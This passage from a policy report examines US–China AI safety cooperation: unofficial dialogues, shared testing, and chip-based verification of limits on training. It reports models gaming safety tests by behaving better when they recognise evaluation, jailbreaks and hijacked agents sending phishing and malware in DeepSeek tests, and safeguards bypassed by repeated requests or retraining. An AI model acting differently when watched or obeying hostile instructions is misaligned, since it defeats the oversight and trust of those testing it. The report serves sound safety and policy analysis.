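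The clearest signs of the talks' influence are in technical work. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-copying and deception. The laboratory then used the framework to test 18 models. Its researchers had signed the Venice statement, which proposed much the same structure, so the talks probably had some influence. But the laboratory's director had already proposed warning lines and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing dialogue and before the Venice one, so the Chinese scientists may have brought the idea to Venice instead of learning it there.

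The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, concludes that international forums helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. Its examples include the British government's 2023 summit and a public statement on the risk of human extinction, so Track II talks were not the only influence. Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech in July 2026, for the first time as far as outsiders know. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that he may have meant preserving human judgement and power, a broader concern than the scientists' fear of a model acting against its makers' instructions.

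Chinese participants' closeness to the state gives them access but makes them harder to trust. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement work for an institute under a Chinese ministry, and China Focus notes that Western researchers cannot always tell independent analysis from an official line. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and tighter limits on China's access to chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose institute was then taking part in informal talks with Americans, told reporters that Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. She may have been giving her own opinion, but Beijing would have agreed with it.

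Even so, hearing an official line can be useful, and anyone can check a technical claim regardless of who makes it. The delegates also do not always praise their governments. Zheng calls the Lima statement "largely symbolic", and Sun writes that human control over weapons is often a formality.

Many American participants, by contrast, are independent but may not represent anyone in power. According to China Focus, experts in Track II talks and the analysts who brief Congress on AI belong to largely separate circles, and there is no procedure for incorporating the glossary's definitions into American technical standards. Former officials such as Kahl know how to reach the government, but they have less influence when the other party runs it.

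### Whether the talks prepared government agreements

*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, 2025) similarly says that statements from unofficial talks informed later official negotiations. The claim about Geneva is plausible, because Kahl and a Brookings colleague published *Laying the Groundwork for US-China AI Dialogue* the month before the meeting. But the title describes an aim, and the timing does not prove that the aim was achieved.

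The Geneva talks suggest that any influence was limited. In March 2024, according to the organisers of the Beijing dialogue, Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to a statement on the dangers of uncontrolled AI. Two months later, according to participants, the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed such dangers as academic. But these may have been different officials, and people are often more encouraging to visiting scientists than to American negotiators.

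The case for crediting Track II talks with the Lima statement is even weaker. Kahl, Xiao and Zheng all discuss the statement in their essays without claiming that the dialogue helped produce it. The United States had already made a broader promise with Britain and France in 2022, so it did not need to get the idea from the talks. Years of discussion may have made Chinese experts more comfortable with the principle, and they may have told officials so, but there is no public record of this.

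Expert proposals seem more likely to have influenced the incident channel, but that idea had so many sources that it would probably have reached the negotiators without any one of them. Horowitz and Scharre suggested a hotline for autonomous systems in 2021, the Venice scientists called for incident reporting in 2024, and Chan proposed emergency lines in early 2026. The attack on Hugging Face also gave officials their own reason to want such a channel. In September 2026, Bessent said that Washington had proposed a notification system, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports.

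To settle the question, historians would need drafts that show wording passing from one group to the other, or officials who say where they got it. Participants usually keep their discussions private so that they can speak freely, which also hides most of the evidence. The talks have probably done more to give the two sides a common vocabulary and personal contacts than to produce any particular agreement. Those contacts would still help an official who had to find a Chinese expert quickly after an AI accident.

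### Talks with Russian experts

Russians are largely missing from both series. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is bilateral, and none of the listed signatories of the four IDAIS statements gives a Russian affiliation. It is unclear whether American and Russian experts hold similar regular talks on AI, since such groups can meet without publicity.

The Pugwash conferences are a Cold War model for these talks. From 1957 they brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons, and in 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to those meetings. A Russian version could begin with AI in missile warning, where Russia has long experience and a false alarm would endanger everyone. Participants could discuss published cases and invented scenarios without revealing how either country's current system works. But Russian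 experts would face the same doubts about their independence as Chinese experts, and while the war in Ukraine continues, they may risk prosecution at home for saying anything useful about military technology.

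## Sharing safety tests and technical standards

People who build and test AI systems could exchange test methods, accident reports and ways to mark AI-made content, which are more practical than the definitions and proposals of the unofficial talks. This work is strongly bottom-up and seldom needs a treaty. But an AI safety method may also help a rival build a better system, a problem that the American weapon locks largely avoided.

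### The 2023 list

In 2023 OpenAI and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists seven measures. Most now exist within countries or among allies, but few between rivals.

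| Measure | Within countries or among allies, 2026 | Between the United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisis hotlines** | Long established | AI incident channel agreed, no known use |
| **Incident sharing** | Public databases, built largely from news reports | No known exchange between engineers |
| **System cards** | Leading American developers publish them | Each side can read what the other publishes |
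| **Marking AI-made content** | Compulsory labels in China, an industry standard in the West | No agreed common standard |
| **Joint red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults)** | Britain and the United States test models together | None known |
| **Table-top exercises** | Common in armed forces | Proposed, but no official one known |
| **Sharing data and tests** | Government institutes have shared test software | Mostly published research |

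A system card describes what a model is for, where it fails and what testers managed to make it do. A rival government can read one without access to the model, and the card could help it interpret strange behaviour after an accident. But the government cannot easily check the card's contents, and the developer may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do.

Marking AI-made content could help when someone forges a leader's orders. In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. One way to mark content is with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. For example, a text generator might favour words from a secret half of its vocabulary. An ordinary writer would use about 100 of them in a 200-word text, and the odds of using 140 by chance are below one in ten million. However, paraphrasing can remove the pattern, and a forger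 can add a watermark to a genuine document to make it look fake.

The other method attaches a cryptographic record of where a file came from and how people have edited it. In a crisis, the record is more useful for proving that a file is real than for catching fakes, since a forger will leave it out. Shoker and colleagues point out that a state can adopt such methods for its own diplomacy without waiting for others. If Washington signed its official videos and had already given Beijing the means to check the signatures, Chinese officials could confirm a genuine statement within seconds.

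### The American and Chinese safety bodies

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the natural American partner for technical exchanges. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had conducted more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do if misused.

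No law requires a developer to submit a model or follow CAISI's advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre had little influence in 2026 when the administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, or when it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI has about $15 million this year, including a loan. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

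CAISI has also lost much of its independence. The White House removed a new director after four days in April, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The next director resigned after a few months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more money and attention. A Chinese partner might trust the centre's science less as a result, but find it easier to get a message to the president.

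China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network rather than an agency. It started in February 2025, mainly to represent China in international discussions. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that CnAISDA's leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. As of June 2025, CnAISDA had no testing programme of its own, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. Andrew Yao, who helped start the scientists' dialogues, is one of its leading figures.

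Several of CnAISDA's members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry, do test models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the government has also begun building a safety test for large models, which covers problems such as data leaks and false statements.

An American engineer who wanted to compare results would therefore need to work with one of the member institutes, perhaps after an introduction from CnAISDA. American officials would have to choose carefully which one, because one member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also provides testing services to the military industry.

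### Compulsory and voluntary testing

China can compel its developers to test their models, whereas testing in the United States is mostly voluntary. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a Chinese system of compulsory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. Newer rules cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-made content, and safeguards for agents are emerging. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says these requirements have not dramatically slowed innovation.

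But Singer and colleagues note that the tests required by China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus on politically sensitive content. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden subjects and still help someone attack a power grid. American testers concentrate on national security dangers such as cyberattacks, but they depend on companies cooperating voluntarily. In September 2026 Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the Associated Press reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

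China and the United States could learn from each other. Chinese regulators have experience running compulsory tests across a whole industry, and American researchers have studied dangerous capabilities for longer. Neither country has a settled way to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a Berkeley researcher, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. A common standard that required testers to record every step an agent takes would help both countries and reveal little about any one model.

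### What the DeepSeek tests showed

American officials have already tested Chinese models without Chinese partners. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The testers used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

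BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8%. When working as an agent, R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hostile instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages and ran malware.

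These rates measure how well safeguards resist an attack, not how much damage a model could do. A weak model that complies with every harmful request may be less dangerous than a strong one that complies occasionally. Even a low rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 30 attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that Britain's AISI got past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by repeating a request. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

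CAISI's 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro was more mixed. It put the model about eight months behind. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but performed worse overall than DeepSeek's own report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. It was cheaper than a comparable American model in five of seven tests, whereas the 2025 evaluation found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. If CAISI had wanted only to discredit DeepSeek, it would have had a reason to omit the 2026 price results. But it also concluded that the American lead was growing, while an independent index showed it roughly constant.

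Chinese developers can reasonably see these tests as attacks on their products. The 2025 report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) quotes the American commerce secretary calling reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also assessed security together with price, popularity and how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. A company that learns about a security flaw from a rival's marketing is less likely to ask that rival for help fixing it.

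This objection is stronger against how Washington presented the results than against the measurements. A Chinese institute could repeat part of the comparison by downloading DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, although it could not download GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI could make future tests more useful to Chinese engineers by privately telling the developer about security flaws before publishing them, and by publishing safety results separately from prices. The two governments could also ask a third country, such as Singapore, to run the same tests on models from both.

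Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a further problem for testers in both countries. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never doing this to doing it nearly as often as American ones. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of real tasks but never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 20% of tests and the second 80%, testers will measure misbehaviour rates of 8% and 2%. The second will look four times as safe, although both are equally dangerous. Engineers in both countries need more realistic tests, so how to design them would be a good subject for an early exchange.

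### Deciding what is safe to share

Before sharing a safety method, a government or company can ask whether sharing it would make the rival's systems more capable, reveal a weakness that the rival could attack, or expose a secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list. It distinguishes between advancing AI in general and helping one rival catch up, and adds the risk of sabotage, such as a partner hiding a backdoor in shared software.

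Some researchers judge that research on verification and common protocols is easier to share than computing infrastructure or evaluations. Verification can be limited to checking claims that a state has already made, and protocols mostly record what both sides know. But a shared computing cluster could be used to train dangerous models, and an evaluation may contain sensitive knowledge. The researchers based these judgements on no measurements and did not compare how much each kind of cooperation would achieve. A protocol that contains only common knowledge is safe to share, but the other side may learn very little from it.

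Even a harmless protocol can be misused for commercial advantage. Trade rules favour international standards over national ones. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese actors using this preference to make foreign companies in China follow standards that Chinese firms had promoted for their own benefit, but regard such misuse as an exception.

Sheehan suggests that Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. But the safety benefit shrinks if the rival then uses the model more. If the accident rate per task falls by 25% and the rival runs the model on a third more tasks, the expected number of accidents stays the same (0.75 × 4/3 = 1).

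An evaluation for biological misuse, for example, can contain some parts that are safe to share and others that are not. To measure how much a model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, testers need difficult questions, correct answers and techniques for drawing out the model's best performance. Those techniques can also improve ordinary products, as the instruction to "think step by step" did. A weapons programme could use a scored set of questions to check whether its model was improving, and attackers could use detailed results to find weak safeguards.

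The United States should therefore withhold the questions, answers, techniques and detailed scores. It could still share which kinds of help it tests for, whether it compares people working with and without the model, who reviews the results, and what happens if a model fails. Companies could also exchange lists of requests that models should refuse, if the lists contain only public information that export rules allow them to share.

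Software may eventually make closer cooperation possible. In a secure evaluation, a locked computing environment runs one side's questions on the other side's model and releases only a score. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on tests that keep data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Rivals would still have to agree on who builds the environment and who checks it for hidden access.

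Incident reports are easier to share if engineers write them after the repair. Unlike an urgent notice between governments, such a report can wait until nobody can exploit the weakness. It can describe the type of failure, the conditions and the remedy without revealing the model's internal design. In 2017, for example, confusion over new touchscreen controls contributed to a collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* that killed ten sailors. American investigators published a report that any navy could learn from.

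AI companies do not yet agree on what counts as an incident. Participants in the 2023 workshop could not agree on a definition or explain why companies would report honestly. Shoker and colleagues note that other industries remove names from reports or use a trusted third party. An AI body could work like the computer emergency response teams that already exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

The risk of sharing is hardest to judge for alignment methods, which train a model to act as its developers intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers they prefer. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful. The basic method is already public, so explaining it gives a rival nothing new. A secret improvement could help a rival's armed forces, because a model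 that follows its owner's intentions more closely will also follow harmful ones. Methods for testing the systems that monitor a model are safer to share, and Bucknall and colleagues see fewer risks in them than in joint tests of the models themselves.

A lot of AI knowledge already passes between the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have co-written more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other country. Some of the knowledge shared also makes AI more capable. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI worldwide. A government should therefore check whether a method is still secret before withholding it.

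### Working in parallel

The two countries could do much of this without a joint institution. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would warn each other about new threats and share approaches to testing, and leave less sensitive subjects to Track II talks. The exchanges would help each country improve its safeguards and learn what the other was doing. Sheehan argues that without this information, leaders will assume the other side is ignoring safety to win the race.

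This approach lets experts question the other side's claims instead of taking them on trust. If a Chinese official says that his country tests for loss of control, American experts can ask how the testers know when a model has recognised a test. Someone with only a prepared statement will struggle to discuss the details, unlike someone who has worked on the problem. The answer shows whether the official understands the risk, but not whether the government will act on it.

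Parallel work suits the present institutions because CAISI is small, CnAISDA is a loose network, and neither could easily run a joint laboratory. Each country would also keep its own tests if a dispute interrupted the talks. Sheehan opposes trading safety measures for looser chip controls because he thinks a government that acted only to win a concession would do the safety work half-heartedly.

The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't require either government to do anything. In the trust game described earlier, evidence that a rival tests seriously would make restraint more attractive, but evidence of poor testing would make it less attractive. Sheehan accepts that parallel work might not be enough and treats binding agreements as a possible later step.

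### Whether shared tests prevent conflict

Shared tests mainly reduce accidents and misuse. They can also make war less likely, because an accident might start a crisis. Suppose American and Chinese AI agents cause 20 serious intrusions a year. If one in ten affects the other country, one in ten of those looks deliberate, and one in ten of those provokes a military response, such a response would occur about once every 50 years on average. Tests that halved the number of intrusions would halve that risk, and an incident channel that halved the number mistaken for attacks would halve it again.

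That calculation leaves out deliberate attacks and the fear of a rival's decisive lead. Shared tests could increase that fear by showing a government how far behind it is.

CAISI's agreements with developers mostly concern commercial models, and CnAISDA's members concentrate on civilian AI. Tests of weapons and warning systems matter more directly for relations between armed forces, but they are more secret. Shoker and colleagues suggest that states could instead publish how they test and approve such systems, including the minimum performance they require and which officials must approve them. The Pentagon already publishes some of this in its directive on autonomous weapons. China and Russia could publish similar rules without revealing any software. Russia's would be especially useful because its forces already use AI in combat. Other governments could not be sure that Russian officers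 followed the rules, but after an accident they would know which office should have approved the weapon and what tests to ask about.

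## Verifying limits on AI development

Parallel safety work leaves each government free to race. To stop a race, the United States and China could agree on a limit, such as a maximum amount of computation for training any one AI model. They have not done so, and neither is likely to accept a limit without a way to verify that the other is keeping it. A company can train a model for months without outsiders noticing, and a government could order the company to keep the training secret.

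Two detailed studies of this problem appeared in July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to catch a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible agreements by how well states could verify them. Both concentrate on chips. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm without leaving a trace, but a large training run needs many thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to power them.

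### How many chips a limit covers

Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a chip performs. Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a typical AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A run at the limit then takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days.

A developer could finish the training run in 100 days with 145,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 170,000 American homes.

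Suppose a government hides a tenth of those chips. The 14,500 hidden chips need only 20 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory might use. They would perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a tenth of the limit, and would take 1,000 days to reach it. So a modest amount of cheating gains the violator little at first.

As algorithms become more efficient, hidden chips can achieve more. If researchers halved the computation needed to reach a given level of capability every year, the hidden chips would soon match what only a training run at the limit could achieve when the agreement began.

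| Years after the agreement | FLOP needed for the original capability | Time the hidden chips need |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 days |
| **1** | 2.5 × 10^26 | 500 days |
| **2** | 1.25 × 10^26 | 250 days |
| **3** | 6.25 × 10^25 | 125 days |

Developers who obey the limit benefit too, so their models become more capable every year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but that would require inspecting more data centres, including smaller ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot use verification to hold back a given capability indefinitely. Verification could give states time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build equivalent ones.

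### Finding hidden chips

A violator can break the limits at a declared data centre or a hidden one. It will choose whichever is less likely to get it caught, so even perfect checks at declared sites achieve little if hidden sites are easy to run. The table compares the main verification methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
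| **Declared data centres** | Nothing alone, but gives inspectors claims to test | Anything left off the list | Locations and capacity | No US–China exchange |
| **Chip inventories** | Chips missing from their declared place | Chips that were never on the list | Suppliers and customers | No shared register |
| **Power and satellite data** | Large sites | Disguised or scattered sites | Few | In use |
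| **Inspections** | Extra chips and hidden rooms | Sites nobody suspects | Layout and security | Routine for nuclear sites, not for AI |
| **Records of computation** | False claims about a run | Runs with no record | Models, data and code | Research |
| **Features on chips** | Banned or unreported work | Work on hacked chips | Models and data, if security fails | Partly on sale, but not secure enough |
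| **Devices beside chips** | Unexplained traffic or power use | Small runs | Traffic, if the device is a spying tool | Research |
| **Whistleblowers** | Any violation that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Whatever staff reveal | Could start soon |

Under an agreement, each government would declare its large data centres and the chips in them. A rival could use the declared locations to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

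A chip inventory would track each chip from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors could check it by asking to see a random sample. If a tenth of the listed chips have gone to a secret site, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip (0.9^29 is about 5%). Sampling only works if the list is complete, and chips that a government bought before the agreement, smuggled in or made at a secret plant would not appear on it. Washington would therefore need access to records from Chinese chip factories, and Beijing would need the same from American companies and their foreign suppliers.

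Satellites can photograph construction, cooling equipment and power lines without the other state's permission, and infrared images show waste heat, but none of this shows what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement to stronger methods because a state could put a data centre underground, under water or inside another kind of building. The state would need specialised contractors to do this, however, and any of them might reveal the site.

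A violator could also spread a training run across several small sites. In the example, each of ten sites would hold 1,450 chips and need only two megawatts. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that dispersed training will work almost as well as training in one place, so they want verification to cover both small and large data centres.

Inspectors can count chips, seal equipment and install cameras. They can also borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear plants against their designs during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines what each of the agency's methods offers for AI. The comparison is limited because inspectors who have found every chip still need to know what the chips are doing, and an AI data centre looks the same whether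 it is running a weather forecast or a banned training run.

### Checking what declared chips compute

A developer can save a detailed record of a training run, including the data, the code and regular snapshots of the unfinished model. Harack and colleagues, building on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, describe how an inspector could use it. The inspector picks a random stretch of training, reruns it from one snapshot and compares the result with the next snapshot. The two should match closely but not exactly, because chips differ slightly. A dishonest developer might forge records that pass this test, so inspectors would need further tests to detect forgeries.

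Genuine records can still be incomplete. In the example, the data centre has 14.5 million chip-days available over 100 days. If the records account for only 13 million, inspectors have to ask what happened to the other 1.5 million. The chips may have been idle, broken or training something else.

A training record contains almost everything a rival would want to steal, so Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides build and guard a neutral data centre together. While a model is training, the developer's machines would give inspectors cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from the data that do not reveal it but later show whether anyone has changed it. The developer would then load the full record into the neutral centre, where software would compare it with the codes and run the rival's tests. As in the secure evaluations described earlier, only the result would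 leave the building. The centre would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies, and in 2025 it was only a design.

Governments could avoid much of this by requiring an arrangement of chips that makes very large runs slow and expensive. Inspectors could check the arrangement without learning anything about a company's models. But the arrangement would also slow legitimate work and might be hard to change if governments revised the limit.

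Some AI chips already have security features useful for verification. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. In secure evaluations, confidential computing can keep each side's data hidden from the other. Together, these features could let a chip sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Nvidia and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

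These features were not designed to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers cannot repair some hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Beijing and Washington would also each have to trust features in the other country's chips.

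Separate devices avoid part of this problem. A network tap records a sample of the data that chips exchange, which inspectors can compare with the work the developer has declared. A power sensor can show that chips are using more electricity than that work requires. Both sides could inspect the devices and oversee their production to make sure nobody had added a function for spying or sabotage. The results would still be imprecise, and inspectors would learn little from encrypted traffic unless the developer shared the key.

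The two studies differ over how soon such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install some of them in as little as several months of concentrated work. Baker and colleagues expect the engineering to be harder, because the most revealing taps would require changes to proprietary hardware beside the chips. Precise power measurements might also need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues' caution seems justified, since Harack and colleagues also leave open how costly and difficult large-scale use would be.

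Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found little sign of such an effort. They identified $4.1 million in grants for one of the main hardware proposals in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for a wider group of hardware projects in 2025. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack still argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal secrets.

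### Using people as a check

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. For a team of 20, the chance would be 18%.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read parts of their employer's declaration in confidence to make reports more likely. An engineer who reads that 40,000 chips were used for weather forecasts all spring may know this is false. Inspectors would also meet employees in person at regular intervals, so that a government could not silence them without the inspectors noticing. Rewards and anonymous reporting could help too. Inspectors could also interview staff about a narrow list of agreed topics and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

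Personnel checks need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them the easiest to introduce quickly. Harack and colleagues are more wary because employees may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement, so they would use these checks mainly to support technical ones. A Chinese or American engineer who told foreign inspectors about a classified state project would also risk a long prison sentence. These checks will also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the programming and testing, because fewer people will need to know about a training run.

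### How likely detection has to be

In the payoff table at the start, a state gets 4 for racing while its rival holds back, 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing. Suppose one state races in secret and its rival has a probability *q* of finding out early. If the rival finds out, it starts racing too, and the violator gets 2. Otherwise, the violator gets 4. On average, secret racing is worth

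4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q*.

Restraint is worth 3, so it pays better when *q* is greater than one half.

Verification can deter cheating even when it is far from perfect. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is about 66% (1 − 0.7^3). But a violator may be able to weaken several methods at once. For example, confining the project to a small, trusted team makes both whistleblowing and interviews less useful.

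The calculation assumes that the rival finds out before the violator has gained anything. If the violator would still get 3.5 after a late discovery, because it has already finished a powerful model, then cheating is still the better choice even if discovery is certain. If each check has a 20% chance of exposing a banned run, inspectors who check every 30 days would make three checks during a 100-day run and have a 49% chance of catching it before it ends, just below the threshold. Checking every 15 days would raise this to 74%. An agreement could instead require approval of a training plan before the chips start work, but companies would probably resist the delay.

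The threshold also depends on how much a government values a secret lead. If it thinks a lead would be decisive and values it at 10 instead of 4, secret racing is worth 10 − 8*q*, and restraint is the better choice only when *q* exceeds 87.5%. Verification is therefore least adequate in this case, which is the one that worries governments most.

The calculation also assumes that the rival responds when it finds a violation and that there are no false alarms. But the rival may hesitate if the evidence is unclear or if acting on it would expose a spy. Inspectors may also wrongly accuse a state that is keeping the agreement. If this happens with probability *f* and leads to mutual racing, restraint is worth only 3 − *f*, and the threshold for *q* rises to (1 + *f*)/2, or 60% if *f* is 20%. An agreement should therefore include steps between suspicion and collapse, such as a request for an explanation,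 a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the data centre in question.

### Why military uses are harder to check

A limit on large training runs would leave out much of military AI, such as the Russian drone with an onboard Nvidia computer. An armed force can also adapt a large civilian model that its developer trained legally. If the adaptation takes 10^22 FLOP, 29 of the chips in the example could do it in ten days. No satellite would detect 29 chips, and a power sensor in a large data centre could easily miss them.

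Once AI software is in a weapon, inspectors would have to examine thousands of drones, ships and vehicles that move around and can be updated as soon as the inspectors leave. A close inspection might also reveal how the weapon finds its targets and how to fool it. An army could lose a battle if it revealed this information, which is a more serious risk than the loss of trade secrets that companies worry about.

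The purpose of a calculation may not be visible either. A model that looks for weaknesses in a computer network does almost the same work for a defender as for an attacker. Random samples work for a training run, but they might miss a single request that helps someone build a weapon. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a "very limited" degree in 2025 and to a "limited" degree after five years of effort.

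The technical methods could work in military data centres because, unlike drones, these stay in one place, but few governments would let a rival inside. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check and seal before the armed forces moved them to a secret location. They also advise governments not to build AI data centres beside other secret facilities, since that would make later inspections harder to accept. Without such an arrangement, a state could declare its most dangerous training run to be military and keep inspectors out.

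### The argument over counting and capping

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that arms control depends on counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day "with no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that computing time, models and engineers are unsuited to inspections or ceilings. According to a note to the article, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

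They also expect China to cheat. They argue that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish. They would rather deny China technology through export controls than negotiate.

The main reply is that inspectors can count chips, even though they cannot count capabilities. Harack and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. To check a limit on training, inspectors need to know how many chips exist, where they are and how long they were used to train one model. They do not need to know whether the model will later write briefs or fraudulent emails. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call for controls on chips, including those that buyers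 already have, and enforcing such controls also requires knowing where the chips are.

Their objection is much stronger against rules on how people use AI. It also shows that the computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. Two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly in what they can do, so a government could accurately verify a limit on computation that no longer prevented the capability it was worried about.

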